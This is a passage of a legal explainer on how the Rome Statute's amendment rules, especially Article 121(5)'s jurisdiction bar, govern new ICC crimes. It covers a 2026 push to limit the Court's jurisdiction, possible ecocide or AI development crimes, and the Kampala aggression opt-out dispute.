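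In a case about Myanmar, the Court's judges held that the 120 states behind the Statute could create an institution whose legal existence even non-members must recognise. They compared it to the United Nations, which also began without every state in the world. Weller finds this "somewhat daring", since the founding of the Court was hardly on the scale of the UN Charter. He has more confidence in an argument from the powers states already have. Any state may try a foreigner for genocide or grave war crimes committed anywhere, so a group of states should be able to give that power to a shared court.

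This second argument is persuasive for the Court's original crimes. It would be weaker for a newly invented one, because states have no recognised right to punish such conduct wherever it happens. The members would have to rely more on each country's ordinary power to punish what foreigners do on its territory.

Opponents of the amendment also doubt that it is meant to protect American soldiers. Kersten points out that the Court's judges recently ended the investigation into alleged American crimes in Afghanistan, and that Trump has openly described the campaign as a defence of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The amendment would benefit Netanyahu, but also Vladimir Putin and Min Aung Hlaing, Myanmar's acting president, for whom the Prosecutor requested an arrest warrant in 2024. Kersten expects the warrant for Putin to disappear if the amendment succeeds, although its drafters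 could presumably leave existing cases untouched.

### What the Assembly decided

The first official response from the Assembly of States Parties was cautious. In October it published a statement in which its Bureau regretted the sanctions and called for their immediate revocation. Meanwhile the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, acknowledged that the Netherlands was negotiating with the United States but gave no details. By late November, according to Kersten, none of the 125 members had publicly ruled out changing the Statute.

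Diplomats were privately considering steps short of an amendment. Several told Reuters that members could "clarify" the Court's power over serving leaders of non-member states, and one mentioned an exemption for soldiers on international missions. They thought blanket immunity for non-members' nationals was unlikely to win support.

A clarification in an Assembly resolution would not need 110 acceptances, but it would have less legal force. Under Article 119, the Court settles any dispute about its judicial functions, so its judges could still reach a different conclusion about their jurisdiction. An exemption binding on the judges would probably need an amendment.

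Human rights groups objected to both routes. In the *Open Letter to States Parties to the Rome Statute* (2 December 2026), the Coalition for the ICC and more than 110 organisations urged members to reject any limit on jurisdiction, whether by amendment or by resolution. They argued that concessions would show powerful states that they can bargain their way out of accountability. They also asked the European Union to activate its Blocking Statute, a law meant to shield people and companies in Europe from the effects of foreign sanctions.

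On 7 December, after a week of negotiations, the members unanimously approved a resolution on how to conduct the talks. Van den Berg reports that it sets up a contact group of up to 11 members, including the Netherlands, to approach non-member states. The group's immediate priority is to get measures threatening the Court's work lifted. The Assembly did not adopt the American demands for limits on investigating political and military leaders, and Article 12 remains unchanged.

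## The rule for crimes: only states that accept are bound

Under Article 121(4), most amendments to the Rome Statute can bind members that have not accepted them, but changes to the crimes cannot. The first sentence of Article 121(5) says that an amendment to Articles 5, 6, 7 or 8 takes effect only for the members that accept it. The second sentence bars the Court from exercising jurisdiction over the amended crime when the crime has certain links to a member that has not accepted the amendment.

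### Entry into force, one state at a time

Under the current wording, which Public.Law reproduces, an amendment to the crimes enters into force "for those States Parties which have accepted the amendment" one year after they deposit their instruments of ratification or acceptance. Each state therefore has its own starting date. If country A accepts on 1 March 2027 and country B on 1 March 2030, the amendment enters into force for A on 1 March 2028 and for B on 1 March 2031.

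There is no minimum number of acceptances. The amendment enters into force for any state that accepts it, however many others refuse. The UN Secretary-General took this approach to the 2010 amendment on poison, gas and expanding bullets in civil wars. The official notice to governments, the United Nations' *Adoption of Amendment to Article 8* (2010), quotes the sentence on entry into force but does not mention the jurisdiction bar.

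As a result, the list of crimes can differ between members. The International Criminal Court's 2021 edition of the Statute includes every amendment to the crimes up to then, but according to a note at the front, that text is the law for members that have ratified all of them. For any other member, a reader has to check which amendments it has accepted.

### The jurisdiction bar

If a member has not accepted an amendment, the Court may not try anyone for "a crime covered by the amendment" if one of that member's nationals committed it or it happened on that member's territory.

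Under this rule, the Court can try a national of one member country for a crime committed in another only if both countries have accepted the amendment. Suppose that country A has accepted the 2017 amendment on blinding laser weapons, and that country B, also a member, has not. If a soldier from A uses such a laser against B's troops inside B, the Court cannot try him, because he committed the crime on B's territory. If a soldier from B uses one inside A, the Court cannot try him, because he is a national of B. A's acceptance therefore does not protect its people from B's soldiers.

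Under Article 12, either link is enough for the original crimes. If the soldier from A had killed prisoners in B, either his nationality or the place of the killings would have given the Court jurisdiction. For a crime added later, the accused's state of nationality and the state where the crime took place must both be members that have accepted the amendment.

The bar blocks only charges under the amendment. If the soldier had deliberately blinded captured troops, the Prosecutor could charge him with wilfully causing great suffering, which has been a war crime under the Statute from the start. The bar matters most for conduct that no older crime covers, such as using the laser against soldiers who are still fighting.

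The rule also does not limit who can ask for an investigation, so B could refer A's use of lasers on A's own territory to the Prosecutor, even though the Court could not prosecute B's soldiers for the same crime. The international lawyer Astrid Reisinger Coracini, in *‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’* (2008), calls this an unusual opportunity.

The rule is harder to apply to crimes that cross a border. If a soldier standing in A aims the laser at guards in B, the crime happens partly in each country, and Article 121(5) does not specify whether part of a crime is enough for the bar to apply. In the Myanmar case, the judges accepted that a crime committed partly on a member's territory can fall within the Court's jurisdiction. If they took the same view of "territory" here, the bar would cover the soldier from A.

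### The compromise of 1998

The rule came out of a larger dispute over whether a state that joined the Court should have to accept its jurisdiction over every crime. In 1994 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed a court with automatic jurisdiction only over genocide. Each member would have had to make a separate declaration to accept jurisdiction over the other crimes.

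By the time governments met in Rome in June 1998, most delegations wanted ratification to cover all the main crimes, but the United States did not. Human Rights Watch (1998) described an American proposal under which a state could ratify the treaty and then decide whether the Court could prosecute its nationals for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The group's Richard Dicker said this would reduce ratification to "a photo opportunity". Delegates were still discussing whether states could choose crimes on 9 July, eight days before the conference ended. The United Nations' *Official Records* (2002) list a draft Article 7 bis on the agenda of three meetings that day. The draft's title proposed an opt-in for "treaty crimes" (offences such as drug trafficking and terrorism, which states had dealt with in separate agreements) and possibly for some of the core crimes.

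Delegates had already discussed amendments on 29 June. Switzerland argued that no single state should have a veto and suggested a five-sixths majority, partly because some countries had no government able to ratify. The United Kingdom wanted ratification by three-quarters of the members, and Kuwait by two-thirds. The United States wanted the members to wait until the Court had some experience, and then to adopt only amendments with overwhelming support.

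The United Nations' *Rolling Text* (1998), a draft of 7 July, had a five-sixths rule for most amendments and a separate rule for the list of crimes. An amendment to the list would bind only the members that accepted it. But if the amendment reflected customary international law (the unwritten rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding), the Assembly could decide that it would bind all members once five-sixths had accepted it. The draft contained no jurisdiction bar.

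Ten days later, the final text added the bar and dropped the exception for customary law. Both changes strengthened the position of states that wanted to decide on new crimes for themselves. The conference's steering committee, the Bureau, negotiated this compromise.

The states that wanted to consent to each crime separately won that right for crimes added later, but failed to get it for nearly all the crimes in the original 1998 list. Article 12(1) made jurisdiction over the original crimes automatic for every member. France had sought an exemption for war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the five permanent members of the Security Council proposed letting states opt out of both for ten years. They got only Article 124, which allows a seven-year exemption for war crimes.

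This did not satisfy several of them. According to the United Nations press release on the final session, *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998), 7 states voted against the Statute and 21 abstained. China voted no and insisted that jurisdiction should rest on state consent. The United States also voted no. A committee had just refused, by 113 votes to 17 with 25 abstentions, to consider its amendment requiring the consent of non-members. Turkey, which had wanted an opt-in and opt-out approach, abstained, as did Singapore, which complained of a "strange fix" on jurisdiction in the last hours.

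Because of a drafting mistake, the text that the conference adopted applied the special rule only to amendments to "article 5". When the drafters finished the paragraph, Article 5 contained both the list of crimes and their definitions. The definitions later moved to Articles 6, 7 and 8, but nobody updated the reference. According to Reisinger Coracini's 2008 article, the committee's chairman called this an inadvertent technical error.

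The UN proposed a correction on 25 September 1998. No government had objected by the deadline of 6 November, and the United Nations' *Rectification of the Statute and Transmission of the Relevant Proces-Verbal* (1998) made the change four days later. It appears in a long list of mostly minor corrections to commas, numbering and wording. The change was important because all the later amendments on war crimes changed Article 8. Without it, a government could have argued that those amendments needed acceptance by seven-eighths of the members and would then bind all of them. Some copies of the treaty, including the one in the University of Minnesota's online library, still have the old wording.

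Even the corrected list of articles leaves out some provisions on the crimes. Incitement to genocide, for example, is in Article 25, so it would be amended under the general rule. The drafters may not have considered such cases. A participant in the Rome talks, writing from the Kampala conference for Cambodia Tribunal Monitor (2010), did not recall thinking through what a new crime might require in the rest of the Statute.

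Members debated the rule again while preparing the aggression amendment. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Special Working Group on the Crime of Aggression* (2008) records that supporters of the rule stressed state sovereignty and thought more countries would join a court that did not impose new crimes on them. They also feared that the general rule would drive some members out, or let just over one-eighth of them block the amendment permanently. Opponents wanted the same law for every member. Both problems arose in the Court's first two decades. The deletion of Article 124 has stalled under the general rule, while amendments on crimes have taken effect, but only for some members.

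### What treaty law would do without the bar

The rule on entry into force follows the default in Articles 34 and 40(4) of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty or amendment does not bind a state that has not joined it. If Article 121 had not mentioned amendments to the crimes, B could still have stayed out of the laser amendment.

The jurisdiction bar is different, because trying a person does not impose a treaty obligation on that person's country. *The Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression Before Activation* (Reisinger Coracini, 2017) makes this distinction and describes it as the general view since the Rome conference.

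Even without the bar, B would have no duties under the laser amendment. But if one of its soldiers used the weapon in A, the Court could try him because the crime happened on A's territory. The Court can already try a non-member's national for an original crime on the same basis. The bar therefore gives B's soldiers a protection that treaty law alone would not.

Even the American argument that the Court needs the consent of the accused's own state does not fully explain the bar on jurisdiction. If A's soldier uses the laser in B, the Court cannot try him, although A has accepted the amendment that made this a crime.

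If a soldier from A uses the laser at home and then flees to B, the Court can try him, because he is a national of A, the crime took place there, and A has accepted the amendment. It is less clear whether B has to arrest him. Article 86 requires members, including B, to cooperate fully with the Court on "crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court". In the debate over aggression, some lawyers argued that this wording already covered aggression, because it had been in Article 5 since 1998. That argument is much weaker for a crime that was not in the Statute when B joined. B could reply that any duty to help prosecute such a crime comes from the amendment, which it has not accepted.

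### Reisinger Coracini's narrower reading

Reisinger Coracini argues in a 2008 article that lawyers have read the bar too broadly and that it should fit the Statute's ordinary jurisdiction rules. In effect, B's refusal would prevent the Court from basing jurisdiction on a link to B, but not on a link to a member that had accepted the amendment. The Court could then try B's soldier for using the laser in A, and A's soldier for using it in B. It would lack jurisdiction only over crimes committed by B's nationals on B's territory.

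She bases this partly on the Court's purpose. Article 5 limits the Court to the most serious crimes of concern to the whole international community. She thinks the members should add only crimes that meet that standard, and she sees no good reason to give the Court less power over such a crime just because they added it later.

Her other argument is that the usual reading produces odd results. Under the 2010 amendment on poison, for example, it can treat a foreign volunteer in a rebel group better than a regular soldier in an invading army. Suppose that A has accepted the amendment and B has not. If B's army invades A and uses poison, the Court can try the soldiers, because poison has been a war crime in conflicts between states since 1998. If a man from B joins a rebel group in A and uses the same poison against A's government, the Court cannot try him, because the use of poison in a civil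 war is covered only by the 2010 amendment and the bar protects him as a national of B.

A member that does not accept an amendment also gives up protection for its own people. If rebels use poison on its territory, the Court cannot try them for it, whatever their nationality. The government may have held back to protect its own army, but its decision also shields the rebels fighting that army from prosecution at the Court.

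The effect of the choice between the two readings can be roughly estimated by counting the possible combinations of a suspect's nationality and the place of the crime. With 125 members, there are 15,625 combinations (125 × 125). If 40 members have accepted an amendment, the usual reading lets the Court act only when the suspect's state and the state where the crime took place are both among those 40, which is 1,600 combinations, or about 10 per cent. The narrower reading requires only one of the two states to have accepted, which is 8,400 combinations, or about 54 per cent. These are not shares of actual crimes, since most people who commit crimes do so in their own country, where the two readings give the same answer. The difference would be largest for wars between states and other crimes that cross borders.

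The main objection is that the words of Article 121(5) are fairly plain. They bar a trial when the crime is committed by a non-accepting member's nationals "or" on its territory, and they make no exception for cases with another link to an accepting member. *Identifying the Rough Edges of the Kampala Compromise* (Manson 2010) defends this kind of literal reading for the crime of aggression. Manson argues that judges should look beyond a provision's natural meaning only when that meaning is inconsistent, ambiguous or absurd. He also sees no contradiction in a court having jurisdiction over a crime but lacking the power to exercise it in some cases, though he accepts that this creates a "two-tier" jurisdiction.

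The narrower reading also makes the bar nearly redundant, because an amendment that is not in force for B would not normally create a link through B anyway. This objection is not decisive, because the bar would still rule out one argument. Under Article 12(1), a state that joins accepts jurisdiction over "the crimes referred to in article 5", and someone might argue that this includes any crime the members later add to the list.

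A completely literal reading also has a problem. If an amendment extended genocide to the destruction of political groups, genocide would become "a crime covered by the amendment", and a member could protect its nationals from prosecution for every kind of genocide by refusing to accept the change. No one at Rome can have intended this. The judges would presumably bar prosecution only for what the amendment added, but to do so they would have to rely on more than the words of the text.

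Still, the plain-text reading is stronger on the main point. The poison example is strange but not absurd, and some lawyers plausibly explain the bar as a privilege of membership, meant to encourage other states to join. Reisinger Coracini acknowledged in 2017 that hers was still a minority view, though she had not abandoned it. Governments and campaigners also base their plans on the usual reading. An options paper on crimeofaggression.info, written for the current effort to widen the Court's power over aggression, notes that the bar could limit any new amendment unless the drafters deal with it specifically.

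### Conduct before acceptance

Acceptance covers only future conduct. Under Article 22, no one is criminally responsible unless the conduct was a crime within the Court's jurisdiction at the time. If State A accepts the laser amendment on 1 March 2027, the amendment takes effect for A on 1 March 2028, and the Court cannot try A's soldiers for having used the weapon at home before that date.

When a case involves two members, the amendment applies from the date the later acceptance takes effect. B's acceptance takes effect on 1 March 2031, so the Court could try a soldier from A for using the laser in B in April 2031, but not for using it there in 2029.

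A prosecutor might still try to reopen the 2029 case, because the bar protects a member that "has not accepted", and by 2031 B has accepted. The prosecutor could argue that the Court always had jurisdiction over A's soldier through his nationality, and that B's acceptance removed the only obstacle to exercising it. The Statute does not expressly rule this out, but the argument fits badly with its general approach of avoiding retroactive punishment, and the judges would probably reject it.

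The same words also cause a problem because, read literally, they end the bar on the day B deposits its instrument of acceptance, a year before the amendment enters into force for B. A cautious government would treat its soldiers as exposed to prosecution from that day, at least when they were in A. The members could avoid both problems by writing a clear starting date into the amendment, as they did for aggression.

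### States that join later

The Statute has no express rule on whether a state that joins the Court after an amendment has entered into force is bound by the new crime automatically or must accept it separately. Under Article 40(5) of the Vienna Convention, a state that joins an amended treaty becomes a party to the amended version unless it expresses a different intention. The old version applies between that state and any party that has not accepted the amendment.

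This default suits an ordinary treaty, in which states owe duties to one another, better than it suits a criminal court. It also fits poorly with Article 121(5), which makes acceptance a separate act. Delegations discussed the problem in June 2008, and the Assembly of States Parties recorded the view that the Statute was ambiguous and the members would have to clarify it. Some delegations pointed out that the French text seemed to give future members the same choice as existing ones. That result had support because a state might be more willing to join if it could postpone a decision on the newer crimes.

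Practice since then favours separate acceptance. When Palestine became a member in 2015, the aggression amendment was already in force for the first states to accept it. Palestine deposited a separate acceptance in June 2016, which counted as the last of the 30 that the amendment required. A model resolution by Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, refers to states that join the Statute "and accept the aggression amendments", as if these were two steps. A new member that wants the whole current list of crimes should therefore deposit acceptances of the amendments along with its ratification.

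### Changing one's mind

A member that opposes a new crime does not need to leave the Court, because it can decline to accept the amendment. The right to withdraw immediately under Article 121(6) therefore does not apply to amendments under the rule for crimes. A member that wants to leave over such an amendment must give the usual year's notice.

A member that has not accepted an amendment could even be worse off if it left the Statute. The bar protects a "State Party", so the state would lose its clear right to that protection, and its nationals might face trial for the new crime if they committed it in an accepting state. However, the members have said that non-members should have the same protection for some of the added war crimes.

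A state that has accepted an amendment will find it harder to reverse its decision. Article 121 has no procedure for revoking an acceptance, and Article 127 provides only for withdrawal from the Statute as a whole. A new government that wanted to undo its predecessor's acceptance of the laser amendment would apparently have to leave the Court, and the amendment would still apply during the year's notice.

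## Whether a wholly new crime falls under the rule for crimes

The crimes rule in Article 121(5) covers amendments "to articles 5, 6, 7 and 8". An amendment that adds a weapon to Article 8 plainly qualifies. A wholly new crime is harder to classify because it normally requires both an addition to the list in Article 5 and a new article defining the crime. The ecocide proposal, for example, would add item (e) to Article 5 and define the crime in Article 8 ter. The rule covers changes to Article 5 but does not mention an Article 8 ter.

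There are three ways to read the Statute here. The new item in Article 5 may bring the whole package under the crimes rule. The general rule may govern the package instead, because the article that defines the crime is not one of the four named. Or each part may follow its own rule. With 125 members, and allowing a year after the latest acceptance, the results would be:

| Reading | After 40 acceptances | After 110 acceptances |
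|---|---|---|
| Crimes rule for the whole package | The crime is in force for 40 members | It is in force for 110, and the jurisdiction bar protects the other 15 |
| General rule for the whole package | It is in force for no one | It is in force for all 125 |
| Each part follows its own rule | Article 5 lists the crime for 40 members, but no definition is in force | The definition binds all 125, but the bar still protects 15 |

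### The new item in Article 5

The rule for crimes, in Article 121(5), fits the text best. Article 5 gives the Court jurisdiction over "the following crimes", so a definition of ecocide elsewhere in the Statute would normally have no effect until ecocide was added to that list. Adding it would plainly amend Article 5. Roger Clark, a law professor who was at the Rome conference, reached the same conclusion about terrorism in *Possible Amendments for the First ICC Review Conference in 2009* (2007). He thought paragraph 5 "fairly clearly" governed its addition, because terrorism would be a new category of crime in Article 5.

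The delegates in Rome seem to have expected new crimes to be added to the existing list. In a resolution attached to the conference's Final Act, they recommended that a later conference consider adding terrorism and drug crimes to "the list of crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court".

The later correction to the crimes rule supports the same reading. According to Reisinger Coracini's 2008 article *‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’*, the chairman who explained the correction said the Bureau had never meant to apply one procedure to the list of crimes and another to their definitions. Article 8 ter would define ecocide as Article 6 defines genocide, so it makes sense to treat the two articles the same way. At a 2005 meeting on aggression in Princeton, one argument was even that the rule was "intended to apply to the inclusion of new crimes" and nothing else. That argument is too narrow, since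 the corrected text names Articles 6 to 8, but it makes new crimes the rule's central case.

### The article that is not on the list

The argument for the general rule starts from the opening words of Article 121(4), "Except as provided in paragraph 5". Paragraph 5 names four articles, and a strict reader can argue that the exception covers only amendments to those articles.

Some delegates argued this way about aggression in June 2008. The Assembly of States Parties recorded their point that Articles 8 bis and 15 bis would be separate new articles and would not change the text of Article 5. Another suggestion at the same meeting was to add Article 8 bis, and possibly 15 bis, to the four articles named in the crimes rule. The members never made that change. It would have amended Article 121, which is not one of the four, so it would have needed acceptance by seven-eighths of the members.

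The point about separate articles was doubtful even for aggression. *The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression* (Kreß and von Holtzendorff, 2010) reproduces the 2009 draft amendments, which began by deleting the second paragraph of Article 5. The delegates had a better argument that aggression was not a new crime, because it had been in Article 5 since 1998 and every member had accepted the Court's jurisdiction over it on joining. The Assembly of States Parties' records from 2009 include a suggestion that, given this advance consent, adoption would be enough without ratification.

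Sponsors of ecocide or an AI development crime could not argue this, because no member has accepted jurisdiction over either. Clark makes the same distinction. He thought that defining aggression would fulfil something Article 5 already provided for, while terrorism would be an addition. Article 8 refers to an annex of prohibited weapons, which was still empty when he wrote. He was inclined to think that putting a weapon in the annex would likewise complete Article 8 and might not count as amending it. Clark called these "knotty questions" and returned to them in *Ambiguities in Articles 5(2), 121 and 123 of the Rome Statute* (2009).

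Applying the general rule to new crimes would also have an odd result. The members could bind Kenya to an entirely new crime without its consent, but not to a ban on one more type of bullet, because that ban would change Article 8. A state's right to refuse might depend on whether the drafters put the definition in a new Article 8 ter or in a new paragraph of Article 8.

Supporters of the general rule care more about equality between members. In the aggression talks, they argued that the crimes rule would in effect allow reservations, an argument the Assembly of States Parties also recorded. Article 120 forbids reservations, but the treaty itself gives every member the choice to stay outside a new crime.

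### Splitting the package

Applying a separate rule to each part of the amendment would work badly, although it follows the article numbers most exactly. If 40 members accepted the ecocide amendment, Article 5 would list ecocide for those 40, but the Court would have no definition to apply. If 110 accepted, the definition would bind every member, but the new item in Article 5 would still bind only those that had accepted it. The sponsors would have to wait as long as under the general rule, and the crime would reach no more members than under the crimes rule.

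In 2008 some members argued that the aggression amendments could be split, with Article 15 bis following the general rule because it was procedural and the definition following the rule for crimes. Others replied that the definition would then take effect before the conditions for using it, and there was broad support for a single procedure. At Kampala, Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland proposed a different split, based on how a case reached the Court. According to Manson, who considers the two paragraphs of Article 121 mutually exclusive, Japan objected that this was not a sound legal basis for such an important distinction.

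A split is easier to defend when a sponsor wants something the new crime does not need, such as the power to put companies on trial. France and Solomon Islands supported this in Rome, but Clark recounts that the conference found no consensus and abandoned it. Sponsors of an AI development crime might revive the idea, since companies build many of the most advanced systems. They would have to change Article 25, which limits the Court's jurisdiction to natural persons. If the change applied to all crimes, it would be hard to present as part of an amendment to Article 5 and would probably need 110 acceptances of its own.

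### The precedent of 2010

At Kampala the members had to choose a procedure for a package that fitted neither paragraph well. It defined aggression and set the conditions for jurisdiction, but it also changed the provisions on individual responsibility, the Elements of Crimes and the rule against trying someone twice. According to *Questions & Answers* (2025), a paper supporting the current proposal to widen the Court's power over aggression, the members recognised that no single amendment provision was "a neat fit". They did not want to divide the package or to follow Japan's suggestion of amending Article 121 first. By consensus, they brought the whole package into force under the first sentence of Article 121(5).

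Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. *Questions & Answers* treats the Kampala decision as evidence of such an agreement, and infers that members may apply the amendment rules flexibly. But it claims this "at least" for a crime already in the Statute in 1998, which leaves open whether members may do the same for new crimes.

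Adding a new crime to the list in Article 5 is clearly an amendment to that article, so it would require less flexibility in applying the rule for crimes than aggression did. The Kampala precedent is more useful for the smaller changes that accompany a new crime. For instance, the ecocide text includes a new paragraph for the preamble, and its sponsors expect that Article 9 may need an adjustment too. They can cite Kampala to argue that these changes should follow the same procedure as the crime.

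Andreas Zimmermann, a professor of international law, doubts that the law of treaties allowed the members in 2010 to bring the amendments into force under Article 121(5) and also require states that had not accepted them to opt out. He examined the problem in *Amending the amendment provisions of the Rome Statute* (2012) and still had "significant reservations" about the procedure in *Alea Iacta Est* (2016). An ecocide or AI amendment that simply followed Article 121(5) would avoid this criticism. The criticism would apply if sponsors named the crimes rule in their resolution but tried to bind members that had not accepted the amendment.

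### Placing the crime outside Articles 5 to 8

Sponsors who wanted to bind every member could try to add the crime without amending Article 5. The Statute already contains some offences that Article 5 does not list. Article 70 gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over offences against its own administration of justice, such as bribing a witness or presenting forged evidence. Members would have to use the general rule to add another offence to Article 70.

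They would also use it if they added conspiracy to commit genocide to Article 25, alongside incitement. The 1948 Genocide Convention makes this conspiracy a crime even if no genocide follows. Clark could not recall any coherent discussion of why the Rome Statute leaves it out, and thought there might be a case for adding it.

The sponsors of an AI development crime could copy this method and write an Article 70 bis. If it worked, the crime would bind all 125 members once 110 had accepted it, and the jurisdiction bar would not apply. The drafters could give the Court jurisdiction whenever the developer was a national of a member state or did the work in one. A government that objected could protect its developers from prosecution only by leaving the Court, and even then they could be tried for work they did in a member state.

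The drawback would be a long wait, because the Court could not try anyone for the new crime until at least 110 members had accepted it. Under the crimes rule, 109 acceptances would be enough for the crime to apply among those 109 members. Even the uncontroversial deletion of Article 124 is still far short of 110 acceptances.

Putting the new crime outside Article 5 would also make the drafting awkward, because Article 12 on jurisdiction, Article 13 on how cases start and Article 77 on prison sentences all refer to the crimes listed there. The new crime would need its own provisions on these matters. Article 70, for example, sets a separate maximum sentence of five years and leaves much of the procedure to the Court's rules.

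The judges might also regard Article 70 bis as a way of evading the crimes rule. Article 5(1), as reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook, limits jurisdiction to "the most serious crimes" and lists them. Article 70 fits this limit because the Court needs some power to protect its own trials. Conspiracy to commit genocide is closely tied to a crime on the list. Building a prohibited AI system has no such connection to the Court's work or to an existing crime.

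The Vienna Convention requires judges to read a treaty in good faith and in the light of its purpose. They could reasonably conclude that Article 70 bis in effect amended the list in Article 5. If they instead accepted this way of adding a crime, members could use it to add terrorism or ecocide, and the right to refuse new crimes would be worth very little. Manson argues that a state that joined before Kampala could reasonably expect the new conditions on aggression to apply to it only if it accepted them. That expectation is stronger for a crime that was not in the Statute when the state joined.

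The sponsors' best reply would be that 110 governments had accepted the text knowing what it would do. Judges would be reluctant to override so many, but those governments cannot consent for the other 15.

### Who decides

The Assembly or Review Conference makes the first decision by naming a paragraph in the resolution that adopts the amendment. The Kampala resolution on aggression named paragraph 5. The ecocide text names neither, so the members would have to choose one before adopting it. The Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression, which supports widening the Court's power over aggression, left both paragraph numbers in brackets in its model resolution. *Harmonizing the ICC's Jurisdiction over all Four Rome Statute Crimes* (2024) drafts the same reform under each paragraph. Political calculation also affects the choice, and *Questions & Answers* prefers the crimes rule partly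 because the seven-eighths threshold could be "virtually impossible to reach".

The UN Secretary-General, as depositary of the treaty, then receives and counts the acceptances and records when the amendment enters into force. The UN Treaty Collection lists the deletion of Article 124 as not yet in force "in accordance with article 121(4)". Reisinger Coracini notes in *‘Amended Most Serious Crimes’* that the depositary's practice is to calculate the seven-eighths from the number of members when an instrument arrives. But the Secretary-General has no power to settle a legal dispute about the procedure. If a state objects to how he has handled an amendment, Article 77 of the Vienna Convention requires him to notify the other states or the competent body of the disagreement.

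The judges make the final decision on this question when a case comes before them. Article 19 requires the Court to satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction in every case, and the accused can challenge that jurisdiction. An AI executive from a member that had not accepted the new crime could argue that the Assembly had chosen the wrong paragraph. Zimmermann describes the Assembly's statements on such questions as "guidance to the Court". They would carry more weight if the members had adopted the resolution by consensus, because 84 votes out of 125 are not an agreement between all the parties.

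The consequences of choosing the wrong rule would depend on which one the Assembly chose. If it chose the crimes rule and 40 members accepted the amendment, a later ruling that the general rule applied would mean that the crime was not in force for anyone, and every prosecution would fail. If it chose the general rule and 110 members accepted, a ruling that the crimes rule applied would leave the crime in force for those 110, and the Court would lose only the cases linked to the other 15. The crime would also turn out to have bound some of the 110 from one year after they accepted it, possibly decades earlier than they expected, although the judges would probably be unwilling to convict anyone for conduct during that earlier period.

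The crimes rule is still the safer choice for sponsors of a new crime. The judges are unlikely to reject the use of that rule, and the Court could start prosecuting the crime without waiting for 110 governments to ratify the amendment.

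## The dispute over aggression: opt-in or opt-out

When the members adopted the aggression amendments in Kampala in 2010, they brought them into force under the crimes rule and gave each member a right to opt out of the Court's jurisdiction. They did not make clear what would happen to a member that neither accepted the amendments nor opted out. On what lawyers call the narrow view, the jurisdiction bar in Article 121(5) fully protects that member's leaders. On the wide view, the Court can try them if they attack a member that has accepted.

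### An opt-out on top of an opt-in

The opt-out is in Article 15 bis(4). The Court may, "in accordance with article 12", try people for aggression by a member state "unless that State Party has previously declared that it does not accept such jurisdiction". The state must lodge this declaration with the Registrar before the act of aggression. It can withdraw the declaration at any time and must reconsider it within three years. Non-members do not need to opt out, because Article 15 bis(5) already excludes aggression by their nationals or on their territory. Neither paragraph applies to Security Council referrals, which come under Article 15 ter.

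An opt-out suggests that the amendments cover members unless they decline, whereas the jurisdiction bar excludes members until they accept. One paragraph of the Kampala resolution, reprinted in the Assembly of States Parties' *Report on the facilitation on the activation of the jurisdiction* (2017), supports both ideas. It brings the amendments into force "in accordance with article 121, paragraph 5", which includes the bar. It also notes that any member may lodge an opt-out before ratifying, which seems unnecessary if the bar already protects that member.

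The confusion came from a compromise. About half the delegations wanted the Court to try only nationals of members that ratified the amendments. The other half wanted the same rule as for genocide and war crimes, under which the victim state's consent is enough. The draft text in Kampala contained two opposing statements on whether the jurisdiction bar applied, and the negotiators deleted both when they added the opt-out. Liechtenstein, which had led much of the work on aggression, took this to mean the opt-out had settled the question. Other delegations said they had left Kampala believing the amendments would not apply to members that did not ratify them.

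### One invasion, two answers

Suppose states A and B are both members of the Court. A has accepted the aggression amendments, and B has neither accepted them nor opted out. B's president orders an invasion of A.

On the wide view, the judges start from Article 15 bis(4). B is a member and has not opted out, so the ordinary rules of Article 12 apply. Those rules require only one link to a state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and the invasion of A's territory provides it, so the Court can try B's president. This assumes that the crime takes place at least partly in A, even if the president gave the order from his own capital.

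On the narrow view, Article 121(5) bars the Court from trying the accused for aggression, whatever A has done, because he is a national of B and B has not accepted the amendments. The Court could still try him for war crimes he ordered during the invasion, since B accepted jurisdiction over those when it joined.

The two views also differ if A is the attacker and B the victim, because the bar covers crimes on a non-accepting member's territory as well. Liechtenstein's *Clarifications regarding the effect of the Kampala amendments on non-ratifying States Parties* (2017) sets out the results of the wide view in a chart. Adding the narrow view gives:

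| Attacking member | Victim member | Wide view | Narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | Trial possible | Trial possible |
| Accepted | Not accepted | Trial possible | No trial |
| Not accepted | Accepted | Trial possible | No trial |
| Not accepted | Not accepted | No trial | No trial |
| Opted out | Either | No trial | No trial |

The first four rows assume that the attacker has not opted out. The 125 members form 15,500 possible pairs of attacker and victim. With the 49 acceptances the Assembly counted in July 2025, the wide view would cover 9,800 of those pairs, or 63 per cent, before subtracting any opt-outs, and the narrow view 2,352, or about 15 per cent.

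Even the wide view would give A limited protection, since a government planning an invasion could opt out the week before.

### The case for the wide view

Liechtenstein set out the wide view in April 2017, and Argentina, Botswana, Samoa, Slovenia and Switzerland followed with a joint paper in August. They started from the original Article 5(2), which the Kampala amendments deleted. Under that article, the members were to adopt a provision defining aggression and "setting out the conditions under which the Court shall exercise jurisdiction". Liechtenstein argued that this mandate, which existed for no other crime, allowed the members to design special conditions for aggression. It also argued that these conditions prevailed over the general rule in Article 121(5), because a specific rule normally overrides a general one.

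Supporters of the opt-out reading also argued that members had consented in advance under Article 12(1), because aggression was already in Article 5 when they joined, and that the Kampala conference only supplied the missing details. The Kampala resolution opens with a reference to Article 12(1). According to Liechtenstein, the negotiators added that reference together with the opt-out to show that the opt-out was based on Article 12(1).

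The objecting states complained that this would bind B to an amendment it had never accepted. The five governments replied in their joint paper that trying B's president would place no treaty obligation on B. They also noted that the objecting states had never denied that the Court could try non-members' nationals for its other crimes.

The most intuitive argument for the opt-out view was that the narrow view makes opting out almost pointless, because a state that is outside the Court's jurisdiction until it ratifies has nothing to opt out of. An aggressor could also avoid jurisdiction in two ways, by declining to ratify or by ratifying and then opting out before going to war. Liechtenstein said that no delegation had ever asked for such a system. It would have meant that the states wanting the broadest jurisdiction had accepted a narrower one than their opponents originally demanded.

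Supporters of the wide view accepted that the jurisdiction bar was meant for new crimes added to the Statute, so the bar would apply to a crime such as ecocide under either camp's reading.

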